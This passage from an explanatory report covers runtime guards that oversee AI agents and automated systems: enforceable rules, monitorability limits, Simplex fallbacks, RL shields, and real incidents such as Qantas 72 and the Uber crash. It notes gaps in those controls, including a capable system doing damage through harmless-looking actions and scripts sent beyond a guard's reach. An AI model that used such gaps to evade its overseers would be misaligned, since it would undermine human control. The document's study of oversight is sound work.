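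The proof that the policy must be a safety property shows that the gate would otherwise allow a violation. If a policy is not a safety property, some infinite run breaks it even though every finite beginning of that run could still continue into an acceptable one. When the gate receives this run, it has to allow each action, because the actions up to and including that one are also the beginning of some acceptable run, and a transparent gate may not interfere with an acceptable run. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden run.

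Ray illustrates this with the confirmation rule. When the assistant proposes a payment, it isn't yet clear whether a confirmation will follow. Blocking the payment may interfere with an assistant that was about to confirm, but if the gate allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the money has already gone. Substitution and random decisions don't help. An edit automaton could enforce the rule by withholding the payment until the confirmation arrived, as it did with the apples.

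This result is only partly due to payments being irreversible. A guard can hold an irreversible payment before it goes out, but Ray's gate is not allowed to delay payments. Whether that ban is realistic depends on where the confirmation comes from. If it comes from the user's accountant, a guard could hold the payment for an hour with little harm, and the user could restate the rule as "no payment before the accountant confirms it", which is a safety property. If the confirmation is the plumber's receipt for the money, it will never come while the guard holds the payment. This is the same problem as with the email and its reply, and rewording the rule will not solve it.

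### Checking the rules by machine

Before relying on a set of rules, people want to know that the rules can block something. Someone might mistakenly write a rule that blocks a transfer only when the day's total is both below $50 and above $500. A guard enforcing this rule would never block anything. It would be useful to have a program that checks whether any sequence of actions could violate a set of rules. Ray shows that such a program is possible for some kinds of rule and impossible for others, depending mainly on how the rules use counters.

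The impossible case needs only two counters that can go up and down and that the rules can test for zero. A simple machine with two such counters can carry out any computation, given enough time. Ray constructs a rule set that imitates one of these machines step by step and treats its halting as the violation. To find out whether anything could ever violate the rules, the checking program would have to determine whether the machine ever halts, and no program can do that for every machine. A guard can still enforce these rules, since each step is easy to follow.

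A program can check a rule set completely if its counters only go up and each rule compares a counter with a fixed number. This covers the rules that people use most, including daily caps, rate limits and "send nothing after revocation". A daily cap starts afresh every morning without resetting a counter, because Ray gives each combination of recipient and day its own counter. Tomorrow's total for the plumber, for example, is kept in a new counter.

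Two simplifications make the check possible. With a cap of $100, every total above 100 has the same consequence, so the checker can treat all of them as 101. This leaves 102 values, from 0 to 101. Each recipient's total is also independent of the others, so the checker needs to examine only one arbitrary recipient, because if any recipient could exceed the cap, that one could too. Both simplifications fail if a rule compares two counters. For example, a rule that payments to the plumber may never exceed payments to the electrician would fall outside the class that Ray proves to be checkable.

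Checking may still take a very long time. Ray places the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the length of the input, but with no such limit on time. Ray's code also compares the simplified rules with the full ones, for caps of up to three and sequences of up to five actions. Ray describes this as a regression check, which is weaker than a machine-checked proof.

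Basin and colleagues had found a similar boundary when they asked whether a guard could enforce a given rule at all. A program can decide this for any rule that a machine with finitely many states can express, and can build the guard if one is possible. No program can decide this for every rule that needs a stack, which is an unlimited memory where the last item in is the first out. The undo rule needs a stack because the system has to retrace any number of steps in reverse, but Basin and colleagues could settle that case by hand.

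### Why not check the whole program in advance?

A guard that checks actions one at a time must run for as long as the system does. No method can avoid this for every program by inspecting it once and proving that it will never do anything forbidden, though that would be more convenient. Some writers have concluded from such impossibility results that nobody can contain advanced AI.

The impossibility follows from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly for every program. A checker that could always tell whether a program will ever email the customer list to a stranger would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program finishes, we could write a new one that runs the original in isolation, where it can't send emails, and then emails the list to a stranger. The new program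 sends the list if and only if the original finishes, so the checker's answer would tell us whether the original finishes. Such a checker therefore can't exist. Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. He proved that no program can decide, for all programs, any question about what they do, unless the answer is the same for every program. This is now called Rice's theorem.

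In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply computability theory to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They assume this AI would contain a program that can run every other program, on input that might be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating that program, which they consider infeasible in both theory and practice.

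The same question applies to robots. *On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) reports that Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann asked whether an observer who inspects and monitors a robot's program can always tell if the robot will always obey given rules of law or ethics. They reached theoretical and practical impossibility results. Yampolskiy's own argument also concerns prediction, since he defines monitoring as the ability to foresee an AI system's advanced capabilities.

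These results all concern predicting what a program will do, and a guard often doesn't need to predict. In the earlier example, a program runs another program and then emails the customer list. A guard on outgoing email doesn't need to determine whether the other program will ever finish. If it never finishes, no email is sent, and if it does, the guard blocks the email. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann ask whether an observer can always judge whether a robot will always obey, whereas the guard on the daily cap only has to check whether 90 plus 20 is more than 100.

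The impossibility results rule out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but they allow one that sometimes returns "don't know". A cautious company could run only the programs that such a checker approves, and accept that it will reject some harmless ones. Rice's theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct, so Anderson could reasonably ask for a guard small enough to verify.

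But a guard that checks one action at a time gives no warning of later problems. If the assistant has to pay three suppliers for a wedding, the guard may allow the payments for flowers and a band, then block the one for food. To enforce a rule such as "pay all three or none", a guard must be able to hold the first two payments until it has checked the third. A guard that can only block actions also can't make the assistant finish a task.

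The more serious limitation is that the rule has to concern something the guard can recognise at the moment of action. A guard can check a payment against a cap, but it often can't tell whether an action will harm people, because the harm may depend on how others respond to an email that looks innocent. To enforce a ban on harm strictly, the guard would have to predict those responses, and checking an action would become as hard as foreseeing its consequences. The arguments about superintelligence still partly apply here, because a very capable system might do most of its damage through actions that are individually unremarkable.

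The same difficulty arises when the assistant writes a script and asks to run it. A guard that checks only this request has to determine what the script will do, and Rice's theorem applies again. The guard can avoid the problem by letting the script start and checking each of its actions in turn, if it can monitor them. If the assistant emails the script to someone else, the script will run on a computer that the guard doesn't cover.

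## What can a guard do when it objects?

Basin and colleagues showed that a guard that can only block actions depends on inaction being acceptable. In many systems it isn't, because an aircraft, for example, keeps moving at several hundred kilometres an hour after its flight software halts. Halting can also do damage by leaving a task half done. Suppose a program moves $500 between two accounts by subtracting it from one and then adding it to the other. If a guard halts the program between the two steps, the $500 is in neither account.

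Guards therefore need other responses, all of which have weaknesses:

| Response | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | Refuse one transfer and let the assistant carry on | May leave a task half finished |
| Halt the system | Stop the assistant altogether | Dangerous if something has to stay in control |
| Replace the action | Turn a sharp steering command into a gentler one | The guard needs a better action to offer |
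| Hand over to a backup | Let a simpler autopilot fly the aircraft | The backup may inherit a hopeless situation |
| Slow down | Limit the assistant to one payment an hour | Only buys time |
| Undo | Put the $500 back in the first account | Useless once the effects have spread |
| Ask a person | Hold a payment until the user approves it | The person may be slow, absent or careless |

A guard that asks a person always has to use one of the other responses too, because it must do something while it waits. A payment can usually wait, but a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres in the five seconds its driver takes to answer.

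Undoing works well when nobody has yet acted on the result. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha gives the example of sorting a list. One sorting program is fast but too complicated to verify, and another is slow but proven correct. A small verified component allows the fast program to rearrange the items but not to add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the system discards it and runs the slow program, so the output is always correct, though it may be slow.

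This relies on a correct list being easy to recognise. A flight command is harder to check, and the guard can't undo a bad one once the aircraft has carried it out. Sha's solution, the Simplex architecture he set out in a 2001 article, is to check whether a simple backup could still recover after the command, which is easier than checking whether the command is correct.

### Handing over to a backup

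A Simplex system has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple, verified backup controller, and verified switching logic that chooses between them. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes the aim as combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

The design depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can bring the system to safety without breaking the rule on the way. This region is smaller than the set of states that are safe at the moment. A car one metre from a wall at 20 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but no backup can save it. The switching logic has to act while the system is still inside the recoverable region. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a test for this, which a system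 with one backup would apply as follows:

1. The switching logic works out every state the system could reach before the next check if the high-performance controller stays in charge.
2. It checks that all of these states are safe.
3. It checks that every state the system could be in at the moment of the next check is recoverable.
4. If both checks succeed, the high-performance controller keeps control. Otherwise the backup takes over at once.

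The system also needs a rule for handing control back. If it did so as soon as the danger passed, the two controllers might alternate rapidly, which can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires the backup to keep control for a minimum time, long enough for the system to settle.

Sha's main example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it. Sha counts the secondary controller as simple because the industry had used its control laws for over 25 years and understood them well, which is good evidence of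 reliability but not a proof.

Since Simplex makes no assumptions about how the guarded part works, that part can be a person. Sha describes a pump that gives a patient recovering from major surgery more morphine at the press of a button. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have planned for. The first condition is close to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof. Timing matters more here than it did for Anderson, whose guard could make a program wait for permission to open a file.

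Systems with several controllers also need to coordinate their guards. Phan and colleagues studied a small rover that must never run out of power. When its battery runs low, the backup for its route planner sends it to the last power station it visited. The planner can calculate how much energy this will take only if the rover retraces its path efficiently, which the advanced navigation software doesn't guarantee. The navigation software must therefore switch to its own backup at the same moment. If the two guards switched separately, the rover could be stranded even if each guard worked perfectly.

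The architecture is less useful where no simple backup can do the job. A plain autopilot can keep an aircraft flying, but if a guard interrupts an AI agent halfway through planning a wedding, no small verified program can finish the planning. The only simple backup is usually to stop and tell the user, which may be enough if the work can wait.

A guard can also correct the controller without replacing it. A safety filter changes each dangerous command as little as possible, while a blending system gradually shifts weight from one controller to the other as danger approaches. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain why they prefer Simplex to these methods. Near the edge of the safe region, a filter may switch on and off so often that the controls chatter and wear out. It may also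 have to solve a hard optimisation problem many times a second. Blending is smoother but harder to prove safe, because the two controllers can cancel each other out. For example, if one steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into the tree.

### How early should a guard brake?

Emergency braking shows how to calculate the edge of a recoverable region. A car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. There is a delay t before the brakes take effect, and the car then slows down at a constant rate b. During the delay it covers a distance vt, and while braking it covers v²/(2b). The guard must therefore act when the obstacle is no closer than

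d = vt + v²/(2b).

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car covers 10 metres before the brakes take effect and 25 metres while they work. The guard must therefore act at 35 metres. If it checks the distance only every tenth of a second, and the half-second delay doesn't include the wait between checks, it needs another 2 metres.

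The 35 metres also depend on the road. On a wet surface the car might slow down at only 4 metres per second squared, which doubles the braking distance to 50 metres and raises the total to 60. The table shows the result of using one fixed threshold in both conditions:

| Guard acts at | Dry road (b = 8) | Wet road (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | Hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s | Hits it at 15.5 m/s |
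| 35 m | Just stops in time | Hits it at 14.1 m/s |
| 60 m | Stops 25 m short | Just stops in time |

A threshold of 60 metres prevents every collision in the table, but it causes false alarms. Suppose the car's main controller always brakes for obstacles by itself, at 40 metres on a dry road. A guard set to 60 metres would override it there every time, while one set to 35 metres never would. Raising a fixed threshold therefore reduces misses on wet roads but adds false alarms on dry ones. A guard that could measure the road's grip could avoid both errors by using 35 metres on dry roads and 60 on wet ones.

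In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, measured the drawbacks of caution in a driving simulator. They paired a learned driving system with a simple guard that detects obstacles by laser and brakes to a full stop. To simulate the learned system failing to notice a parked obstacle, they replayed commands it had given on an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the guard and in none with it.

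They then moved the obstacle to the next lane, where it was no danger. The unguarded car finished its route in all ten runs, but the guarded car finished only once, because the guard kept braking for the obstacle. A run ended whenever the guard brought the car to a stop, so these figures don't show whether the car could have continued afterwards. When the guard also received the learned driver's estimate of where the lanes were, it braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, released the throttle for those in the next lane and ignored those further away. The car then finished seven runs out of ten, still without a collision.

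The better result depends on the learned driver's lane estimate, although safety standards normally forbid a guard to rely on unverified learned software. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guard still protects against missed obstacles as long as the lane estimate is right. But if the learned driver misses an obstacle and also places the lanes wrongly, the guard may just release the throttle instead of braking as it should. The researchers accept this slightly higher risk in exchange for fewer unnecessary stops.

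The researchers also tested a guard that reports the reason for its objection before it takes over. In a different simulator, the guard sent the obstacle's location to the route planner and requested a new plan, with the emergency stop as a fallback. The car finished 29 of 39 runs. This works only if the planner responds early enough, so a guard that gives the main system another chance has to object before the last moment when it could safely take over.

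### Shields for systems that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, coming to favour the actions that earn more. Without a guard, a car learning this way may have to drive off a cliff, perhaps many times, before it learns not to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a guard called a shield between the program and its surroundings, so that the program can experiment without taking actions that could lead to disaster.

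One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner has to save energy by choosing when to open the valve.

Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield from two simple machines. One is a safety automaton, of the kind Schneider described, which tracks whether the rules still hold. The other is a rough model of the tank, which records how the water level could change next. Together they define a game between the controller and its environment. In each round, the environment changes the water level within the model's limits, and then the controller chooses a valve setting. The controller wins if it never breaks a rule, whatever the environment does.

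The winning region, W, is the set of states from which the controller can always win. A program finds it by working backwards from the unsafe states. If the tank holds 98 litres and the valve has to stay open for one more second, the level could reach 100, so the program removes that state. It then removes the state with 96 litres and two seconds left, and the one with 94 litres and three seconds left. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at 94 litres but allows it at 93. The full game for this small tank has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

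While the learner runs, the shield consults the result. If g is the current state of the game, l is the latest observation and δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows action a, the set of safe actions is

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

The shield can give the learner this list before it chooses, or check the choice afterwards and replace it if it isn't on the list. The winning region resembles the recoverable region in Simplex, but it contains every state from which some strategy would work, not just the states that one particular backup can handle. Solving the game also produces such a strategy, so nobody has to design a backup separately.

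Alshiekh and colleagues wanted the shield to interfere as little as possible, and they prove that it forbids an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. In practice, the shield can still block harmless actions. If hot water is running at full rate, opening the valve at 95 litres might be harmless, but the shield must allow for somebody turning off the tap.

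They tested shields in 2017 on small simulated tasks, including robots on a grid, a car driving round a block, the water tank and the video game Seaquest. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing when its training ended. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the score. In every task, learners with shields did at least as well as those without.

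When a shield replaces a learning program's bad choices, however, the program may never stop making them. If it receives the reward for the corrected action, it gets no signal that its original choice was dangerous. Even if it receives a penalty instead, Alshiekh and colleagues can't guarantee that its final behaviour will be safe without the shield, so the shield must stay in place after training.

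The choice of replacement action also affects how well the system performs. In one grid task, the robot found the best route only when it could submit a ranked list of three actions, from which the shield took the first safe one; when it could submit just one action, it took a worse route. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that later shields commonly pick a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback. Their shield simulates a few steps ahead and chooses a safe action that it predicts will lead to a good result. In their grid worlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path.

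### What if the model is wrong?

Every guarantee in this section holds only if the guard's model of the world is accurate. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but argue that a model is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the situation. Their game treats any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller. If the inlet pipe delivered 3 litres a second instead of 2, the tank could overflow even though the proof was correct. The braking guard has the same weakness on a wet road. Bansal and colleagues assume that sensors and brakes work and that obstacles don't move, which excludes pedestrians stepping into the road.

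Jäger and colleagues measured how much a mismatch can matter. They built a Simplex guard for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path, then deliberately made the main controller steer the wrong way. The guard checked the robot's course every 0.05 seconds. They varied how many of these steps it looked ahead, and recorded the robot's largest distance from the path:

| Steps ahead | Simulation that matches the guard's model | Realistic simulation, circular path | Real robot, circular paths |
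|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | Not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In the matching simulation, looking one step ahead kept the robot within its limit in all 4,000 runs, as the theory predicted. In the realistic simulation, which added wheel slip and sensor noise, the robot strayed more than three metres with the same guard. Looking ten steps ahead was enough in that simulation but not always on the real robot, and only 15 steps worked in every setup.

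The guard's proof therefore didn't supply the safety margin that the real robot needed. Jäger and colleagues found that margin by experiment, which gives weaker assurance. With 15 steps, the guard took over about 70 times on the real robot without a violation, but even if those were independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 4%. Each decision took the guard 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the 50 milliseconds between checks.

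A guard also needs reliable information about the system's position. Crenshaw worked on a set of test cars that sometimes collided because an overhead camera tracked them poorly. Her Simplex version included a confidence estimate with each position, so that the system could stop any car whose position was uncertain, a response that is sensible in a laboratory but less so on a motorway.

Researchers have proposed shields that work with probabilities instead of certainties, partly because a guard that plans for everything its model allows can be too cautious to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated robot that crosses slippery ground near lava, with a 10% chance of slipping on each slippery tile. The shield calculates the risk of every action in every state, and the experiments set the permitted risk at 1% or 0.1%. Either limit would rule out any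 step where a single slip could send the robot into the lava. The limit needs to cover the whole run, because a guard that accepted an independent 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps would allow a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

Using probabilities makes a shield less rigid, but the probabilities have to be accurate. They can be estimated from experience, though *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a shield built on plain estimates loses its guarantee, and adds a margin for statistical uncertainty. For example, if a robot has crossed an icy patch 100 times without slipping, the plain estimate of the risk is zero, but the data are also consistent with a risk of about 3%. A shield with a limit of 1% should then keep the robot off the ice until it has data from roughly 300 safe crossings. Those data can come from a simulator, a human driver or a period of looser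 limits.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model, the shield and the learner's behaviour together as experience accumulates. It still assumes that the designers know which states exist and which can follow which, so it can correct wrong probabilities but cannot account for a danger the designers left out. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of how risky each action is instead of an explicit model of the environment. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, which is likely to be lowest early in training, when the shield is most needed because the learner has little experience.

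## What have automatic safeguards done in aircraft, cars and markets?

Fighter jets, airliners, cars and stock exchanges have used software guards for years, so the guards' record there is easier to judge than their record with AI agents. But the evidence is uneven, because independent investigators write long reports on the failures, while many figures on the successes come from the organisations that built or bought the guards.

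### The F-16's ground collision system

A fighter pilot who faints in a hard turn or concentrates on a target for too long may fly a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force's research laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them.

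The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at once, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It waits to act until the path comes too close to the ground, when recovery is about to become impossible. It then takes over, performs the manoeuvre and hands the aircraft back to the pilot.

Its designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent collisions with the ground. According to an introduction by the FAA VAIL Project, the system therefore does nothing if there is doubt about whether the danger is real or whether its manoeuvre would help. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, likewise specifies that the system should activate only when needed to avoid a collision.

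This order suits fighter aircraft because their pilots often fly low on purpose. Needless pull-ups could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire, and pilots would soon stop trusting a system that kept making them. The designers accepted some misses to keep false alarms rare. Defence Blog adds that the pilot can override the system.

Auto GCAS made one of its early saves when a trainee from an allied country, call sign Ocho, lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, reports that the system carried out its avoidance manoeuvre as intended. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the aircraft automatically rolling upright. Ocho later met engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system.

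Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the highest published count. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Neither page is dated, so the difference may be a single later save. The system is still in use. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician servicing its components in March 2026.

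These counts come from the system's maker and its main customer, and each depends on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. This is easy to judge if the pilot was unconscious but harder if the pilot was only distracted. The FAA VAIL Project provides better evidence, reporting that the F-16 had no crash of this kind in more than eight years after the system was installed. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such deaths is weaker evidence because it describes what the system should be able to do rather than what it has done.

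### Qantas flight 72

The Airbus A330's flight computers guard against stalls. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes so steep that the wings lose lift. When the computers detect an excessive angle, they lower the nose, whatever the pilot is doing.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth, in no danger of stalling, when its nose suddenly dropped. The captain pulled back on his control stick immediately, but the aircraft took about two seconds to respond. More than 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts undone, and the drop threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in up to the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 of them seriously.

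The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) took three years to investigate. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the dive to false readings from one of the aircraft's three air data units and a gap in how the flight computers filtered them. The filter worked as follows:

1. The computers normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2, and compared all three units for consistency.
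2. If unit 1 or unit 2 suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers ignored the new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next readings as valid.

This dealt with a single false spike but let through a second one 1.2 seconds after the first. In the ATSB's reconstruction, unit 1 was reporting 50.6 degrees at that moment and unit 2 was correctly reporting 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26. Two protective functions then acted together to move the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, with one contributing 4 degrees and the other 6. A higher false reading would have done less harm, because an average above 30 degrees would have switched off the first function.

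The aircraft also had spare flight computers. After the first dive, one of them took over, and less than three minutes later it caused a second, milder dive in response to the same faulty unit. The spare ran the same filter, so this was a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes both a system and its backup fail.

Airbus had introduced the gap while fixing a problem that flight tests revealed in an earlier version of the filter, and did not catch the gap in its reviews and simulations. The ATSB found only one such accident in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, a rate within the certification limits for an event of this severity. Airbus has since removed the 1.2-second memory, and the computers now reject a unit whose readings keep jumping.

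Until the new software was ready, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that behaved this way. When another Qantas A330 had the same fault that December, its crew switched the unit off after 28 seconds, which removed the risk of a dive. The crew of flight 72 had received a stream of warnings, but none indicated that the pilots should turn off the part of the unit that was sending false angles to the flight computers.

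Flight 72 could have ended much worse if the aircraft's designers had given the guard more power. The ATSB thought the fault was very unlikely to destroy an aircraft, partly because the protections were restricted or inactive near the ground. The MCAS software on Boeing's 737 MAX lacked comparable limits. It could push the nose down repeatedly when a single sensor indicated a high angle of attack. False readings led to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed 346 people.

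### Automatic emergency braking

Road crashes are common enough that researchers can measure how many a guard prevents by comparing crash rates, without judging whether it prevented a crash in each case. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, compared cars with automatic braking to similar cars without it. Those with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often. In 2025, a partnership of carmakers and the US government reported nearly the same reduction, 49%, from a much larger set of crashes.

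The benefit for pedestrians is smaller. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but no reduction on unlit roads in the dark. The partnership put the reduction in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles at only 9%. The back of a car is large, reflective and usually moving in the same direction, so it is easier to detect than a person crossing the road at night.

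Some cars also brake automatically when nothing is in the way. In February 2022 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 complaints of needless braking, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. This is roughly one complaint for every 6,000 cars, although many drivers never report such problems to a regulator. A car that stops suddenly on a clear road may be hit from behind, which is the kind of crash that automatic braking is meant to prevent.

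### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with a factory-fitted automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber had set the braking system to switch off whenever its own software was driving.

Uber's software had an emergency braking function too, but with severe restrictions. In May 2018 the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had made a preliminary finding that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber relied on a human operator to intervene, but the system wasn't designed to alert her.

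The final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives separate reasons for the two restrictions. Volvo and Uber considered the factory braking system incompatible with Uber's software because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which system's command to follow if both signaled it to brake. The concern about false alarms applied to Uber's own software. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If it then calculated that its permitted braking couldn't prevent the crash, it would only slow the car gradually and sound an alert.

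The recorded data show how this worked out:

| Seconds before impact | What Uber's software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassified her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle, discarding her past movements each time |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around an unknown object partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began the one-second wait |
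| 0.2 | Ended the wait, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. If it had braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit her at less than 20 miles per hour, but a further limit on how abruptly the car could brake ruled this out. The software correctly calculated that braking so late could not prevent the collision, but a slower collision would have given her a better chance of surviving.

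Volvo later simulated what its factory automatic braking system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's path and speed. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. The NTSB still concluded that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

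The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the driving time. Uber had disabled one guard and restrained another, then relied on a person to supervise the system, a kind of job that people do badly.

When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it kept Volvo's automatic braking on. Engineers had fixed the original incompatibility by moving Uber's radars to another frequency and giving the car a rule for choosing between two braking commands. Uber also removed the one-second wait, and reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum speed of 25 miles per hour.

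### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

A fund manager had set a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. High-frequency traders were raising the volume by passing contracts back and forth among themselves, so the program sold faster as real buyers were running out. Its rule would have been reasonable if heavy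 trading had meant plenty of buyers.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-Mini market, had a guard called Stop Logic that pauses trading when the next trades would set off a cascade of sales at ever lower prices. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during a pause. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the guard triggered at 2:45:28 p.m. and stopped trading for five seconds; selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

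CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with ultimately leading to the rally that day. Slides from the SEC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the Stop Logic pause. The timing makes CME's claim plausible, but nobody can test whether prices would have recovered without the pause, and CME was judging its own safeguard. The selling program had no part in the recovery. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, it kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising.

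The pause also covered only the futures. It worked well there, but the panic had already spread to other markets. As the E-Mini recovered, buyers disappeared for many individual shares, and some trades went through at a penny or at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those shortly before.

### Knight Capital

Besides pauses that protect a market from its traders, trading firms need protection from their own software. Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an October 2013 order.

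Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old function, so when the market opened, that server began running the old function. The function should have stopped sending orders once a customer's request was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and had never retested the rest of the function. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

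The SEC found several missing controls:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving the system with the customer orders that had entered it.
- One account had a $2 million limit on its positions, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop trading.
- The main risk-monitoring tool depended on people watching it and raised no automatic alerts.
- Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight hadn't set these up as alerts and staff didn't act on them.

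Knight therefore had monitors but no enforcer where it needed one. A limit based on a simple running total, like the email assistant's daily cap, could have blocked the excess orders almost as soon as they began. Staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old function too.

### What trading rules now require

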